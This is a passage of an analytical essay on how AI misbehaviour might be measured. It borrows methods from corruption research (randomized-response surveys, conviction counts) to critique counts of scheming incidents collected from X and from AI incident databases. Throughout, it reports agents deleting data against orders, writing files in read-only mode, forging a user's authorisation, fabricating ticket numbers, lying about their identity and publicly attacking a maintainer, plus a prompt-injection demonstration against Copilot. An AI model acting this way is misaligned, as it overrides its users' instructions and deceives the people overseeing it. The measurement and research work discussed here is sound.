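The 34 per cent is a share of people, although UNODC's own summary describes it as a share of interactions with officials. Someone who dealt with officials twenty times and paid a bribe once counts as a bribe-payer, so the share of interactions that involved a bribe is probably much lower. The same confusion could arise with AI, because an agent could have lied to a large share of its users even if only a tiny share of sessions contained a lie.

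An average over all officials also hides large differences between types of official. Nurses and teachers in Nigeria meet many people and seldom take bribes from them. Prosecutors and land registry officers take bribes from a larger share of the few people they meet. If more people needed the land registry next year, the national bribery rate could rise even if no official became more corrupt.

### How coin tosses reveal false answers

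People who have paid a bribe may not admit it in a survey. Kraay and Murrell (2016), in *Misunderestimating Corruption*, used a survey of firms in Peru and household surveys in nine Asian countries to estimate how many bribes go unmentioned for this reason. In Peru, 19.4 per cent of 527 firms said that firms like theirs made informal payments to officials, an answer researchers usually treat as an admission.

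The Peruvian interviewers also asked ten questions about other awkward conduct, such as underpaying taxes or dismissing an employee unfairly. Before each question, the respondent tossed a coin in private. They had to answer "yes" regardless of the truth if it landed heads, and honestly if it landed tails. Nobody else could tell whether a "yes" was an admission or an answer required by the coin, and the technique's inventor hoped this would make people more candid.

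The method didn't work. If everyone had followed the rules, at least half of the answers to each question would have been "yes". Kraay and Murrell analysed the seven most sensitive questions, and in Peru fewer than half of the answers to each were "yes".

This failure was useful because it showed who was hiding something. A respondent who follows the rules can answer "no" seven times only by tossing seven tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128, or about 0.8 per cent. In Peru, 14.4 per cent of respondents answered "no" all seven times. Nearly all of them must have broken the rules, though nobody can tell which of them had also paid a bribe. Kraay and Murrell call people reticent if they sometimes answer falsely to avoid suspicion.

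Counting people with seven "no" answers finds only the most consistent of the reticent, since others conceal some things and admit others. Kraay and Murrell therefore built a model with four unknowns:

- r, the share of respondents who are reticent
- q, the chance that a reticent person conceals the truth on a given question
- g, the share of reticent people who have done the thing in question
- k, the guilt of candid people as a fraction of the guilt of reticent people, so that a share k × g of candid people have done it

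Candid people who have paid bribes always admit it, while reticent ones admit it only when they happen not to conceal it:

**admitted share = (1 − r) × k × g + r × g × (1 − q)**

The true share is the same expression without the final (1 − q), so the survey misses a share of r × q × g. Kraay and Murrell found the four unknowns using four features of the data: the share of "yes" answers to the direct question, the share on the coin questions, the correlation between the two, and how much the number of "yes" answers varied from person to person. For example, a large cluster of people who never say "yes" implies that reticent people conceal the truth on most questions.

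The estimates for Peru were that 55.6 per cent of respondents were reticent, that reticent respondents concealed the truth 76.3 per cent of the time, and that 90.1 per cent of them were guilty. Adding the product of these figures, 38.2 percentage points, raises the estimate from 19.4 to 57.6 per cent.

| Country | Admitted (%) | Corrected estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Peru (firms) | 19.4 | 57.6 |
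| India | 20.7 | 48.7 |
| Pakistan | 15.2 | 32.6 |
| Mongolia | 21.0 | 31.8 |
| Thailand | 20.4 | 30.6 |
| Cambodia | 16.6 | 26.1 |
| Bangladesh | 13.5 | 20.6 |
| Sri Lanka | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Malaysia | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Indonesia | 7.4 | 9.0 |

In the Asian countries, the corrected figure was on average 1.7 times the admitted one. The correction varied too much for a single multiplier to work for all ten surveys, and it changed how some countries ranked. Pakistan, for example, appeared to have less bribery than Cambodia, Thailand or Mongolia before the correction and slightly or considerably more afterwards.

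The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. For Peru, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval from about 24 to 91 per cent, although a second estimation method gave a similar central figure, 54 per cent, with less uncertainty. The model also assumes, for no obvious reason, that each group is as likely to have paid bribes as to have done any of the other things on the list, such as lying on a job application. Some innocent people may also refuse to say "yes" after heads because it sounds like a confession, and they would look reticent. Kraay and Murrell left out Afghanistan and the Philippines because the model did not fit the answers there.

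Reticence can affect the denominator too. A respondent who expects the bribery question can deny having met any officials, and so drop out of the group with contact. A later paper, *Doing the Survey Two-Step*, examines this problem with two-stage questions.

### Whether people fear a government interviewer

If people conceal bribes because they fear the state, a government statistics office would be the wrong body to ask about them. *'Fear of the State' in governance surveys* (Calvo, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud, 2019) investigates this in eight African countries. It compares answers to more than twenty questions on democracy, trust and perceived corruption in surveys by national statistics offices with answers to similar questions asked by Afrobarometer, a research network that presents itself as independent.

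Afrobarometer's interviewers told people they did not work for the government, but 47 per cent of respondents still thought the government or a related body was behind the survey. Earlier researchers had found that people who believed this gave more favourable answers, and had attributed this to fear. Calvo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they combined the eight countries. For example, these respondents expressed more trust in the president.

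But the pattern was inconsistent. In Cameroon, people who believed they were talking to the government trusted several institutions less than others did. In some countries, people who believed the government was the sponsor also said they trusted their neighbours more, though that question carries little risk. Calvo and colleagues concluded that people who take an interviewer for an official differ from others to begin with, perhaps because they feel closer to the ruling party. When they compared the two sets of surveys directly, government interviewers did not systematically get more favourable answers.

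This is reassuring about who runs a survey, but it doesn't show that people answer honestly. Nearly half of Afrobarometer's respondents already thought they were talking to the government, so the direct comparison would show only about half of any effect of that belief. The questions were also about opinions of institutions, not bribes the respondents had paid, which people may hide from any interviewer regardless of employer.

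### Collecting screenshots from X

Unlike people who have paid bribes, many AI users complain in public, often with a screenshot, although embarrassment or confidentiality rules may keep others quiet. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such complaints from X, formerly Twitter, for *Scheming in the wild*. All three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and AISI funded the project.

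The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer. They also counted behaviour that was only covert, or only contrary to what the user wanted, and called all of it "scheming-related". In most of the incidents they describe, an AI system disobeyed an instruction or lied about its work.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
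|---|---|---|
| Posts found by keyword search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and selected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then discarded plainly irrelevant posts, such as advertisements and jokes, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones.

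Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and an innocent explanation had to be less plausible. The model was supposed to give a 0 if there was no transcript, and the lower score if two seemed possible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also excluded behaviour that came from experiments.

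The last stage removed duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups whose posts mentioned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. One incident accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. An agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw had deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop.

A review of the larger groups corrected some merging errors but may have introduced others. It split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, even though Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe one as a later report of a database deletion and another as a follow-up about a codebase the agent had wiped. Errors of this size hardly affect a total of 698 incidents.

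The threshold matters more, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. A slightly stricter grader could therefore have removed most of the incidents. Only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library who had rejected its code.

### How far to trust the grader

To check the grader, two human experts scored 52 posts and then settled on a consensus score for each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of nine models.

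The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which contains less random error than either score alone. The model could therefore agree with the consensus more closely than the two people agreed with each other, without being a better judge than a human expert.

The check was also too small to measure how often the grader wrongly counted irrelevant posts, which is the error that matters most here. Only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more, so even a very low rate of this error would account for much of the total. If the grader wrongly gave a 5 to 1 in 500 of the irrelevant posts, more than 360 of the 895 would be false. The researchers could not have detected a rate that low with 52 posts, which they had also picked to include examples of each behaviour. In a better check, people would read a random sample of a few hundred posts that scored 5 or more, and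 another sample of those that scored just below 5.

Screenshots do not always contain enough information to distinguish misbehaviour from error, or a real screenshot from a fake. In one incident, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, and say that poor understanding may be a better explanation than scheming for several of the most damaging incidents.

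User reports are still valuable evidence. If even a small fraction of them is genuine, AI agents sometimes break clear instructions in ordinary use, not only in laboratories. In one report, an agent made up a message from its user authorising it to deploy a website, then insisted that the user had written it. In another, OpenAI's Codex noted that it was in read-only mode and wrote a file anyway.

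### Whether misbehaviour rose fivefold

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests showed that day-to-day chance could not explain the increase, but they could not identify the cause. One possible cause is that more people were posting about AI, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with two baselines. The number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts that mentioned AI and expressed any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

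Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives a rise of about 2.9-fold in incidents per screened post. This removes the effect of anything that increased all screened posts equally, such as growth in the number of people on X who share alarming screenshots of AI. A change of grader can't explain the remaining rise either, since the same model scored the posts from every month. But several other causes would raise the number of incidents faster than the number of screened posts.

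The most obvious is the use of agents. The screened posts include complaints about both chatbots and agents, and a chatbot can lie but usually can't delete a database. If people switched from chatting to delegating tasks over the winter, more of the complaints would concern serious acts, even if each agent session was as safe as before. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025. OpenAI released new versions of its coding model in December and February, and in February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a feature for running teams of agents.

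New products could affect the count in other ways. People who try a new tool in its first weeks are still learning what it does, often grant it too much access, and like to post about it. The new models might also be more prone to misbehave, which would raise the true rate. The baseline cannot distinguish such a rise from greater use.

Viral stories can raise incident counts even after duplicates are merged. Merging reduced the 112 posts about the deleted emails to one incident. But a user who reads that story may check their own agent more closely, find that it has deleted something, and post about it. That post correctly counts as a separate incident, though the user might never have noticed or reported it without the story.

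The score depends on the evidence a user posts as well as on the AI's behaviour, so posting habits affect it. A post that says only "my agent lied to me" gets a 0, while one that adds a clear screenshot of the exchange may get a 5. If people learned to post fuller transcripts, a larger share of complaints would qualify. Because so many incidents score exactly at the threshold, even a modest improvement in evidence could change that share substantially.

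Two modest changes could explain the whole remainder. If agent sessions doubled relative to other uses of AI, and the share of agent users' complaints with a usable transcript rose by 45 per cent, incidents per screened post would rise 2.9-fold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. These figures are hypothetical, but neither is implausible for five months in which so many agents came out.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise could reflect a greater tendency to misbehave, more use of agents or changes in reporting, and that they lack the denominator needed to choose between these explanations. The data do support the narrower conclusion that well-documented complaints about AI misbehaviour grew much faster on X than general complaints about AI. Researchers could learn more by following a single model version for several months. If incidents involving that unchanged model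 kept rising, the likely cause would be greater use or reporting.

### The Observatory's count in summer 2026

CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, also with AISI funding. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News outlets reported the rise under headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

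That increase followed an unusually low June, which averaged 5.3 incidents a day. July's average of 9.9 a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the earlier study's last month, February to March. If the method stayed the same, incidents rose fivefold over the winter, had halved by June and then returned to their March level. They may since have reached a new record, as DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), an automatically generated brief, gives an average of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August. That would be only 13 per cent above the March level, after five months in which agents had presumably become more common.

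A count that can halve and double within a few months is a poor basis for claims about a trend. Models can change quickly, so the true rate could have moved this much, but bursts of public attention and product launches could also explain the swings. The period covered by the total of 1,664 incidents is also unclear. DoNews gives it as a cumulative figure up to 9 August, while The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) assigns more than 1,600 incidents to 2026 alone. If DoNews is right, the total may include the incidents in the original study from late 2025.

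The Observatory's researchers also told reporters that a growing proportion of incidents showed more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions. Growth in AI use affects a proportion less than a count. But the proportion still depends on which incidents people choose to post, and they may post fewer minor ones as agents become familiar. News-based databases can add another distortion. The OECD's incident monitor lists the publication of the original study as a separate AI incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

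### What posts cannot show

Unlike respondents to the Nigerian survey, whom interviewers selected, users of X decide for themselves whether to report an incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that these users are disproportionately technology professionals and enthusiasts, so the incidents they report probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent AI in hospitals, schools and government offices. A nurse whose AI system invents an entry in a patient's notes is unlikely to post a screenshot, and privacy rules would probably forbid it.

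The reports on X also lack a denominator like the 56 per cent of Nigerians who had dealt with an official, because nobody knows how many agent sessions X users ran in those five months. The 698 incidents would be about 1 in 10,000 sessions if users ran 7 million, and about 1 in a million if they ran 700 million. The real number of incidents must be higher than 698, since most users don't post, but there is no way to estimate from X how much higher.

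Users also can't report what they don't notice, so the X study includes only lies that somebody discovered. If models became better at lying, users might post fewer reports. Grok told one user for months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, and admitted the truth only when the user confronted it. An agent that said it was Claude Opus kept up the pretence for seven hours before confessing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model's stated reasoning differing from its real reasoning, and they suggest that users would rarely spot one.

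Experience with AI may not make users much better at noticing misbehaviour. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all respondents. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample 48 per cent. Spotting a false claim in an agent's report is a different skill, but users who are confident in their understanding of AI may not be better at that either.

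### What a survey of AI users would ask

There appears to be no representative survey of how often users experience AI misbehaviour. Existing surveys either measure something else or rely on self-selected respondents. A Deloitte survey, reported in EMARKETER's *One in 3 genAI users encounter inaccuracies or misleading outputs*, found that 33 per cent of American users had encountered inaccurate or misleading output, most of which would be error rather than misbehaviour. In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter asked his readers whether they had seen AI agents do harm. His examples, which include agents that acted after being told not to, escaped a sandbox or deleted live data, are a good source of survey questions. But people who have seen such harm are more likely to answer his poll.

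Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers, with support from Rubrik, a company that sells data security. It reported that 98 per cent of organisations had already experienced a disruptive incident related to an agent. This is compatible with a very low rate of incidents per session, because large organisations run so many sessions. If 1 session in 10,000 went wrong, an organisation that had run 40,000 sessions would have a 98 per cent chance of at least one incident. A "disruptive incident" could also be an outage, an attack or an honest mistake.

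A better survey would start, like Nigeria's, with a random sample of adults and a question about exposure, which here means whether they have used an AI agent. It should cover roughly the past month rather than the past year, because people use agents more often than they visit government offices and forget the details sooner.

| Question about the past month | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Did you use an AI system that could edit files, run commands, send messages or buy things? | Finds the people who were exposed |
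| Which product did you use, for what, and about how many times? | Gives a rate per session for each product and kind of task |
| Did it do something you had told it not to do? | Counts disobedience |
| Did it say it had done something that it had not done? | Counts false reports |
| What had you asked for, and what happened? | Allows a reader to remove errors and misuse |
| How did you find out, and how often do you check its work? | Shows how much users may be missing |
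| Did you tell the company, post about it or tell nobody? | Shows how incidents reach other counts |

Suppose interviewers reach 10,000 adults, of whom 1,500 used an agent in the past month. If 75 of those users (5 per cent) describe a genuine case of misbehaviour, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 4 to 6 per cent, which is precise enough to be useful. If the 1,500 users ran 60,000 sessions in total and described 90 acts, the rate would be 1.5 noticed acts per 1,000 sessions. That figure would be rougher, because few people remember how many sessions they ran.

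The question about checking could give a rough first estimate of how many false claims users miss. Suppose that 6 per cent of users who always check their agent's work report a false claim of success, but only 2 per cent of those who rarely check. If the two groups give their agents similar work, those who rarely check miss about two-thirds of the false claims they would find if they always checked. The groups may well differ, since people probably check more carefully when a task is hard or an agent has misled them before. Survey designers could address this by asking a random half of the users to check every result for the following month, though the survey would still miss lies that careful checking doesn't detect.

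False answers would be less of a problem than in bribery surveys, but would still matter. An engineer whose agent wiped a company database may want to hide it, particularly if the agent had access that company policy forbids. Coin-toss questions about breaking workplace rules would help estimate how many employees are not answering truthfully. The designers could also randomise whether the invitation comes from a university, a government body or an AI company, and ask respondents at the end who they think is behind the survey. Afrobarometer's experience suggests that many would name the wrong organisation.

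Such a survey would be too small to catch rare, severe acts, but it could measure the everyday disobedience and false reporting that most of the posts on X describe. It could also show whether these problems became more common, relative to the amount of use, from one year to the next.

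## Corruption convictions and AI incident databases

A court or a newspaper can record a single severe case that a survey would probably miss. Researchers who compare corruption between US states have therefore often counted federal convictions per head. These counts do not depend on anyone's opinion, and each conviction is based on a court's finding about what a particular person did.

### Convictions and the number of prosecutors

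A state's conviction count depends on how many prosecutors work there as well as how corrupt its officials are. *Enforcement and Public Corruption* (Alt and Lassen, 2010) studied US states from 1977 to 2003. Hiring more federal prosecutors could deter corruption and so reduce convictions. It could also increase convictions without any change in corruption, if existing prosecutors had more cases than they could handle. The second effect was stronger, so more prosecutors led to more convictions, other things equal. The paper found only limited evidence of deterrence, mostly in the later years.

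Prosecutors pursued only about one in three of the cases that investigators referred to them, so extra staff could greatly increase the number of prosecutions. Suppose a state's prosecutors receive 90 referrals a year and pursue 30. If they hire enough people to pursue 40, and win as often as before, convictions rise by a third even if officials behave no differently.

The government may send prosecutors to places where corruption is already common, which would link staff numbers to convictions even if extra staff made no difference. Alt and Lassen tried to correct for this by using political influences on where prosecutors go, and the estimated effect of staffing became larger. The correction is imperfect because politics may also affect convictions directly. Alt and Lassen cite research that found partisan priorities in corruption cases among US attorneys, whom the President appoints. Whatever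 the exact size of the effect, a fall in convictions could mean that deterrence is working or that prosecutors have lost staff.

Researchers also disagree about how reliable the records are. Alt and Lassen considered their conviction data reliable, but *Measuring Public Corruption in the United States* (Cordis and Milyo, 2016) called the federal figures in most such studies "of dubious quality and provenance". The figures come from the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which asks federal prosecutors about their past cases and reports the totals to Congress. *Public corruption by officials may not be as rampant as reported* (Milyo, 2016) says that prosecutors report inconsistently over time and across the country.

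Administrative records of individual cases are better, but their categories can change too. In an earlier version of their paper, Cordis and Milyo wrote that one federal source stopped identifying corruption cases when it changed its classification in 2001. They instead used data from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group at Syracuse University that obtains case records under freedom of information law.

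Milyo concluded from more than 16,000 cases since 1986 that corruption convictions were declining and that only about 2 per cent of cases involved elected or high-ranking officials. He called this an objective picture of public corruption. It is a more accurate picture of what prosecutors and courts did, but the share of senior officials could be low because they are rarely corrupt or because cases against them are hard to prove, which gives prosecutors who want a high conviction rate a reason to avoid such cases.

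Short-term changes are even harder to interpret. TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for March 2026* (2026) lists 49 new prosecutions that month, more than three times as many as in February but about a quarter fewer than five years earlier. Officials' honesty almost certainly did not change that much in a month. Many prosecutions also concern acts from earlier years, and Fazekas and Ferrali's *Advances in measuring corruption and agenda for the future* (2023) attributes part of the delay between a corrupt act and a conviction to the length of proceedings.

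Laarni Escresa and Lucio Picci tried to avoid the effect of local enforcement by counting bribery cases that foreign authorities pursued. If American prosecutors punish a company for bribing officials in another country, the case enters the count even if those officials' own government would never have investigated. But the count depends on how hard foreign prosecutors work and how much business their companies do in each country, and it misses domestic bribes, such as those citizens pay to local police.

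### How news becomes an entry

Most entries in AI incident databases are not based on a prosecution or court ruling. The editors work mainly from news stories, so journalists and their readers influence the count as much as prosecutors influence the number of convictions. Three public databases are widely used: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the repository of AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares the AIID with AIAAIC, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID with the OECD monitor.

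| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where entries come from | Articles and other documents that contributors submit | Clusters of articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service | Submissions, which anyone can make |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible future harm (a hazard) | Incidents and controversies about AI, algorithms and automation |
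| Size | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | 905 entries in May 2024 |

In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a "report" is an article and an "incident" is an event, which can have many reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach a later lawsuit or investigation to the original incident rather than open a new one. Before creating an incident, an editor has to identify a specific event and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors do not judge whether the allegations are true, so incident titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

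This test selects for harm, which AI misbehaviour doesn't always cause. If a coding agent lies about having run its tests and the user finds out before anyone relies on the code, the database would normally exclude the event. Atherton and McGregor also usually exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed, such as when a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. But an incident can involve a system that did exactly what a fraudster told it to do.

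When the same system causes similar harm in a similar way, editors can record the new event as a "variant" of the existing incident. This saves a small staff from writing up every mistake by a face-recognition camera, for example, but it makes the total closer to a count of the kinds of failure than of how often they happen. If an agent began deleting the wrong folder ten times as often, the number of incidents might barely change.

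The OECD monitor uses language models instead of editors. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with about 1,000 AI-related news events. A small model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each event's articles individually, and the most common label among them overrides the event's original label. To find duplicates, software selects the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether any describes the same event.

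AIAAIC has the broadest scope. Its entries include Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images and scientific journals publishing papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene argue that the journal example doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC's own definition requires an event that "becomes public", so it excludes failures that companies keep hidden.

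### One blog post and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. The table compares two examples. The first is the highest-scoring incident from the study of complaints on X, in which a coding agent called MJ Rathbun allegedly attacked a maintainer of the Matplotlib software library in a blog post in February 2026. The second is an invented case in which an agent tells a company that it has run tests it skipped.

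| Filter | The blog post | The invented false test report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The maintainer could read the post | The program seems to work, so nobody checks |
| Attribution: someone recognises the AI's part in it | The post came from a known coding agent | A fault appears months later and managers blame a programmer |
| Recording: evidence exists and survives | The post was on a public website | The company has deleted the session log |
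| Disclosure: someone reports it | Journalists wrote about it | The company prefers to fix the fault quietly |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | The AIID lists it as Incident 1373 | There is no article to submit |
| Scope: the event meets the definition | Damage to a reputation is a harm | A fault that the company fixes before it matters is not |

The chances of passing each filter multiply, like the chances of being noticed, reported and recorded in the equation for recorded cases. If a dramatic public event has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, it has about a 53 per cent chance of passing all six. A quieter event with a 50 per cent chance at each filter has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing them all. A modest disadvantage at every filter makes the quieter event about 34 times less likely to appear.

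News coverage can also create further incidents. Ars Technica, a technology news site, retracted an article about the Matplotlib case because it presented apparently AI-generated text as quotations from the maintainer. The AIID correctly lists this as a separate incident, since a different failure caused a different harm by misquoting him, but it would not have happened if the first incident had gone unreported.

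Even a well-documented entry may not show whether the AI misbehaved. If the agent's owner had told it to attack the maintainer, the case would be misuse rather than misbehaviour by the AI. The AIID includes both kinds of case, so it does not have to distinguish between them.

### Counts that follow the search

Stanford University's annual AI Index counted 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. Neither figure is final, because editors keep adding older events to the database, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

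The additions for February to April 2026 show how this happens. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added in those three months, at least eight of which date from 2024. During that period, Atherton was intensively searching Balkan and other southeastern European news sources for events the database had missed. The searches turned up a fake 2023 video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić and several fake medical advertisements from 2024. If he had searched South American newspapers instead, the database would have shown more harm in South America and less in the Balkans.

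A few people's efforts can change the AIID's total because so few people submit most of its incidents. When Agarwal and Nene examined the database in May 2024, seven submitters accounted for 462 of its 657 incidents, or about 70 per cent. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may be many people, and another was AIAAIC. Atherton alone had submitted 149. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made submissions by 2026, and that most of those who corresponded with the database sent in articles they happened to read rather than searching systematically.

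Automation removes the dependence on a few volunteers but introduces other errors. The OECD monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. Coverage of court cases, anniversaries and long investigations usually appears well after that. A single death could produce one entry when it happens, another when the family sues and a third when the company settles.

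Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only 1 case for 2024 and 3 for 2025 remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Changes in method can also affect the count. The OECD introduced its language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries with them, so a comparison across that date could partly reflect the change of classifier, just as the 2001 reclassification disrupted US corruption records. The same OECD page gives an average of around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* more cautiously describes the trends as patterns in media coverage.

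### More cases with a lower rate

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the true number of harmful self-harm conversations. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with figures for total chatbot use and OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly. Their result resembles the invented example of the company's agent, in which cases rose while the rate fell.

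| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two-thirds, while their rate nearly halved. Over the same period, matching incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose from 2 to 12, although six of the 12 were safety tests or general reports rather than individual cases.

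The sizes of these estimates are not very reliable. OpenAI measured bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so applying its percentages to all relevant conversations probably makes the totals too high. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The direction is more plausible, but when they allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, their analysis gave a weight of only 59 per cent to the combination of more exposure and a lower rate, about 32 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent to a rising rate.

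### How little of the record is AI misbehaviour

Most entries in these databases are not about AI misbehaviour. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a language model classifies the AIID's incidents and labels about half of them as intentional. The tracker's largest category is malicious actors, mostly fraudsters and other manipulators, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Someone who clones a celebrity's face to sell a miracle cream, for example, is misusing a system that does what they want.

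Atherton's 109 new incidents are a similar mix. Consumer scams account for 22, political misinformation for 16, sexual abuse and harassment for 11, and hacking and other hostile uses for 5. These mostly deliberate harms make up about half the total. Only 7 incidents, about 6 per cent, are failures by agents or workflow tools.

Some of those seven may be errors rather than misbehaviour. An agent built with the coding tool Cursor reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment. Another completed a programming task that a project had set aside for a newcomer to learn from. Whether either agent broke an instruction depends on what its user had told it. The AIID's editors have no reason to find this out, because they class all unintended harm as "failure". Another nine incidents involve chatbots and companions, and some of those conversations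 probably broke the developer's rules. Even if all nine did, and all seven agent failures were misbehaviour, the share would be about 15 per cent.

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) could rise entirely because deepfakes have become cheaper to make. A researcher using the AIID to study AI misbehaviour would first have to read and reclassify the incidents, and would be left with a few dozen cases from a source that mainly records public harm.

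### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer catalogue that repairs some of these faults. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidate events. Software proposed links between possible duplicates, a curator reviewed every proposal, and 487 records remained after merging. Each record needs a working source and an exact supporting quotation. A second person checked all the labels but could see the first person's decisions, and so may have been too ready to agree.

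Most usefully, the registry separates real harm from demonstrations, and AI failures from attacks. The Replit agent's deletion of a live database during a code freeze counts as real harm. Researchers' finding that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data counts as a demonstration, because no customer had lost anything.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
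| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Security weakness that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

The 92 failures without an attacker are the closest thing in the registry to a list of AI misbehaviour, though they also include honest errors. All but five caused real harm. Harmless disobedience is probably more common than this suggests but seldom becomes public.

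Kumar and colleagues warn that their percentages reflect who publishes, not how risky agents are. Of all records, 38 per cent involve real harm, but if security researchers published another 200 weaknesses with the usual tiny number of victims, the share would drop to 27 per cent without any agent becoming safer. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of those 336 records, 24 per cent involve real harm, but the share rises to 31 per cent without that website and to 40 per cent without the ten largest publishers.

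The same problem affects the comparison between fully autonomous systems and assistants. Real harm appears in 54 per cent of the records for autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those for assistants. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the records for autonomous systems also include more events from ordinary use, while those for assistants include a larger share of researchers' demonstrations. Careful merging cannot fix this, because the 115 duplicates alone provide no information about events that no source reported.

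### Lessons from aviation reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the system and offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days. The FAA recommends using the reports to find hazards and the events that lead up to accidents, but advises against using them to determine distributions or trends. Some staff don't know about the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and people are more likely to report serious events.

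This advice applies even more strongly to AI. Aviation authorities know roughly how many flights take place, so they could divide reports by flights, but the result would still depend on the unknown share of events that people report. AI incident databases usually lack the number of uses as well, and a user or company that reports an AI failure gets no comparable protection. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain what the database misses.

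NASA surveyed a sample of pilots to track safety incidents instead of waiting for reports, but a review found the results unfit for measuring rates or trends, as Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*. A survey of AI users would need careful testing before anyone relied on it.

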